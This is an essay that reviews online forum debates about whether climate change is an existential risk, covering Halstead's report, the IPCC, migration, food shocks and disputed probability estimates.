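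Warming lengthens the growing season in cold places, but much of northern Canada has thin, acidic soil because glaciers scraped the rock bare during the last ice age. Hultgren and colleagues also expect North America's existing farms to lose about a fifth of their yields under a mid-range emissions scenario, so new fields in the north would first have to make up for losses further south. Another poster added that floods, wildfires and pests would spread north too. A better harvest in Manitoba also wouldn't help a Central American farmer whose maize fails unless the farmer could afford to buy some of it.

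Pessimistic posters replied that humanity has never experienced such a climate, and one concluded that the past is irrelevant. No civilisation has lived through 3 °C of warming, but if the past is irrelevant, it can't support a prediction of collapse either. Another poster said that the coming climate had not existed for over 30 million years, but only 3 million years ago the planet was about 3 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

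### "Billions will have to move"

In an older LessWrong discussion, one commenter expected climate change to kill several billion people, and imagined floods and hunger causing mass migration that would bring down countries. Many people are in danger, but such forecasts often count all of them as future migrants, when most displaced people stay in their own country.

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, is less pessimistic. It predicts that climate change will increase the number of migrants by about 10% at most, and calls the effect bad but not catastrophic. The migration estimate may be right, but low migration is not reassuring if people are staying in lethal heat because they can't afford to leave.

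### "Population is going to fall anyway"

People sometimes argue that the world's population will fall anyway, so the problem will shrink by itself. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the 2080s, but the fall would come too late to reduce warming by much. Lower birth rates would leave fewer people at risk, but they would not make deaths from famine or heat less serious.

### "Read the IPCC instead"

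In the comments on the LessWrong summary, one reader asked why people relied on Halstead's report instead of reading the IPCC's reports, which give a level of confidence for each claim. For physical science, the IPCC's reports are the better source. The summary describes the Atlantic overturning circulation as a system of wind currents rather than ocean currents, a mistake that a brief check of an IPCC report would have prevented.

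Another reader asked whether people could learn anything useful about existential risk from the IPCC. After a brief look at the latest report, they had found little beyond obvious points, such as that "humans will not go extinct in the median outcome". The IPCC has written little about collapse, so its reports can't settle whether collapse is likely.

People on both sides use what the IPCC leaves out as evidence. In the older LessWrong discussion, one commenter noted that the IPCC's summary for policymakers contains no warning of human extinction, and concluded that anyone who thinks the risk is substantial is disputing the scientific consensus. In the EA Forum dispute, A.C.Skraeling argued that the IPCC has to moderate its conclusions for political reasons.

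Peter Watson, a climate scientist who had reviewed parts of Halstead's report, disagreed with A.C.Skraeling. Watson hadn't got that impression from the IPCC's reports or from talking to colleagues who write them, and could even think of a case, involving sea ice, where the IPCC seemed to have put too much weight on predictions of large changes. But Watson agreed that the IPCC doesn't discuss unlikely disasters enough.

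The reader who recommended the IPCC made perhaps the most useful point in the LessWrong thread, which is that even if scientists don't agree that extreme impacts are likely, they may not agree that such impacts are unlikely either.

### "No serious scientist says extinction"

A 2022 EA Forum post of 80,000 Hours' climate profile reproduced only the part about direct extinction. Haydn, a researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, commented that this was odd, because essentially no serious researcher thinks there is a significant chance that climate change will cause extinction directly. Haydn nonetheless considered climate change roughly as important as nuclear war and pandemics. Another commenter replied that many young people believe humanity is doomed, and that this is a good reason to address the claim.

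Haydn's statement is accurate as long as it includes the word "directly". Without that word, people can take it to mean that no serious researcher worries about collapse or about a war that climate change helps to start, when in fact some do.

Haydn was more worried about sudden shocks to the food supply than about average harvests. A critic answered that world food prices had risen by 200% between 2004 and 2011, far more than any rise the critic had seen projected from climate change. The United Nations' food price index in fact rose by about 100% over that period. The critic was right that the world survived this shock, but export bans and unrest followed it, and nobody has seen the effects of a much larger one.

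### "The models leave out the worst"

The most careful version of this argument came from a climate scientist on the EA Forum in 2022. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of warming above 3 °C and a 1% chance of warming above 6 °C, and that civilisation would certainly collapse above 6 °C. The risk of collapse is then 1%. Now add a 2% chance that 3 °C would be enough:

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02

A small doubt about how much warming civilisation can withstand has doubled the estimated risk of collapse. If the chance of collapse at 3 °C is 30%, as the science writer Mark Lynas has suggested, the total risk is at least 15%. Physics and past climates help scientists estimate how much the planet will warm, but no such evidence exists for the temperature at which a global civilisation fails. The scientist concluded that much of the disagreement is a matter of intuition, and that a high estimate is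 not obviously unreasonable.

One critic replied that economic models put the cost of 4 °C of warming at around 5 to 10% of world output, and asked what omission could make them so badly wrong. Another argued that if the models show only small disruptions to food, water and energy, those disruptions would not start a war or a mass migration. The scientist answered that the disruptions might look small only because the models leave out the ways one failure causes another.

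Most of the models leave out war and state failure, which is a real gap. But the calculation gives no evidence for the 2% or the 30%. Another commenter asked why the discussion should start from 30% rather than 5% or 90%, and nobody had a good answer. The same reasoning would make almost any poorly understood danger look large.

### Why the threads seldom settle

People use "existential" in several senses, sometimes within one conversation. The LessWrong summary criticises politicians who call climate change an existential threat, on the assumption that they mean everyone will die. On the EA Forum, where the summary also appeared, one reader objected that politicians use the word loosely, and quoted an MIT article in which the philosopher Kieran Setiya uses it to describe a threat to the survival of a culture, such as that of the Inuit.

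People can also agree that climate change is not an existential risk but disagree about how dangerous it is. One LessWrong commenter entirely agreed that it is "not a credible x-risk" (existential risk), and then described how failed harvests might kill up to 600 million people over several decades, about seven times the highest modelled death toll.

Commenters in an earlier EA Forum thread argued about whether the term "existential risk" should depend on how likely a disaster is. One pointed out that most people call asteroids an existential risk, although the chance that one wipes out humanity this century may be only one in a million. If extreme climate change has a 3% chance of happening and would destroy a fifth of humanity's long-term potential, the expected loss is 0.6% of that potential, which is 6,000 times the expected loss from asteroids. By that standard, climate change counts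 as an existential risk too. Another commenter objected that poverty would then count as well.

People also disagree about who has to prove what. Critics of the worst-case view ask what exactly would destroy civilisation at 3 °C of warming, while its defenders ask how anyone can be sure that nothing would. The first demand is hard to meet because past collapses usually had several causes that few people could have listed in advance. The second is impossible to meet for any danger. It would be fairer to ask both sides for a probability and for evidence that would change it.

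Some threads shift from climate change to how a person can do the most good. A LessWrong user asked whether Extinction Rebellion's scientific case was sound and whether protest was the best response. The first person to answer spent about half the reply on careers and neglected problems, arguing that a scientist who makes solar panels slightly more efficient does more good than a protester, and that one more person would add little to the millions already working on the climate. That might be useful career advice, but it doesn't help anyone judge how bad climate change will be.

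Halstead's post is more careful about this, and warns readers not to take its ranking of problems to mean that climate change doesn't matter.

Credentials seldom settle an argument either. When critics questioned his use of the literature, Halstead listed 19 reviewers, including professors of climate science and a member of Extinction Rebellion. The critics replied that commenting on a draft is not the same as peer review, in which an independent editor can refuse to publish. Watson said he had checked the sections he was given much as he would a journal article, but had not reviewed the overall method. By 2025 the LessWrong summary called the report "thoroughly vetted by 19 experts". This overstates how closely anyone had examined the conclusion, because most of the reviewers had read only the sections in their own field.

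The EA Forum dispute also became personal. A.C.Skraeling accused Halstead of arguing in bad faith, and Halstead wrongly guessed that A.C.Skraeling was a particular researcher who had criticised the movement. Moderators responded to both the accusation and the guess. Meanwhile, users downvoted Gideon's original questions, which made it look as though asking them had been wrong.

### Where people changed their minds

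In the LessWrong thread, one commenter wrote that anyone could "prove" within hours that climate change is not an existential risk. Another had spent several hours on the question and was still unconvinced. They thought the risk was below 1% but could not confidently put it below 0.1%, because climate models might fail in extreme conditions. The first commenter conceded that "prove" was a strong word and put the chance that humanity avoids extinction from climate change at between 99.9% and 99.99%. The second asked whether that was per year or in total. It was the total. Once both had given numbers, they turned out to agree on almost everything except whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 should be called "existential".

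On the Straight Dope board, one poster asked who "we" referred to in the question of how long we have left. The poster thought the direct effects of climate change might take centuries or millennia to end society, if they ever did, but that violence by desperate people could do great damage within two or three decades, while rich people in some places went on living comfortably. Once the poster had separated direct from indirect harm, and rich places from poor ones, the pessimist who had started the thread replied, "I more or less agree."

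Halstead also conceded specific points when commenters challenged particular claims that anyone could check. To show how neglected other catastrophic risks are, he had asked readers to imagine a world that spent only a million dollars on climate change. A commenter pointed out that governments spend billions of dollars on defence against biological weapons and give nuclear weapons a great deal of attention, and Halstead said he would amend the passage. In another exchange, a commenter objected that economic models which stop in 2100 in effect ignore all later damage. Halstead first answered a different objection, about discounting, and then admitted that he had misread the comment.

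80,000 Hours has changed its numbers too. In its 2022 profile, it suggested that if the direct risk of extinction was about 1 in 10,000, the indirect risk would be at most ten times higher, or about 1 in 1,000. A commenter objected that nothing connects the two numbers. In the current profile, 80,000 Hours allows a much wider gap between them, but still estimates the indirect risk from the direct one.

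A reader checked some of the claims in the EA Forum copy of the summary of Halstead's report against their sources, and about half were wrong. For example, the summary said that Halstead expected warming to cause about 40,000 extra deaths in war by 2100, but the passage the reader found in the report was about battle deaths in Africa rising to 40,000. The summary's author called the errors embarrassing and promised to fix them, but the LessWrong copy still contains the claim about war deaths. The reader then looked for the model behind Halstead's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk, but the spreadsheet had been deleted, and the institute the reader asked for a backup apparently didn't have one.
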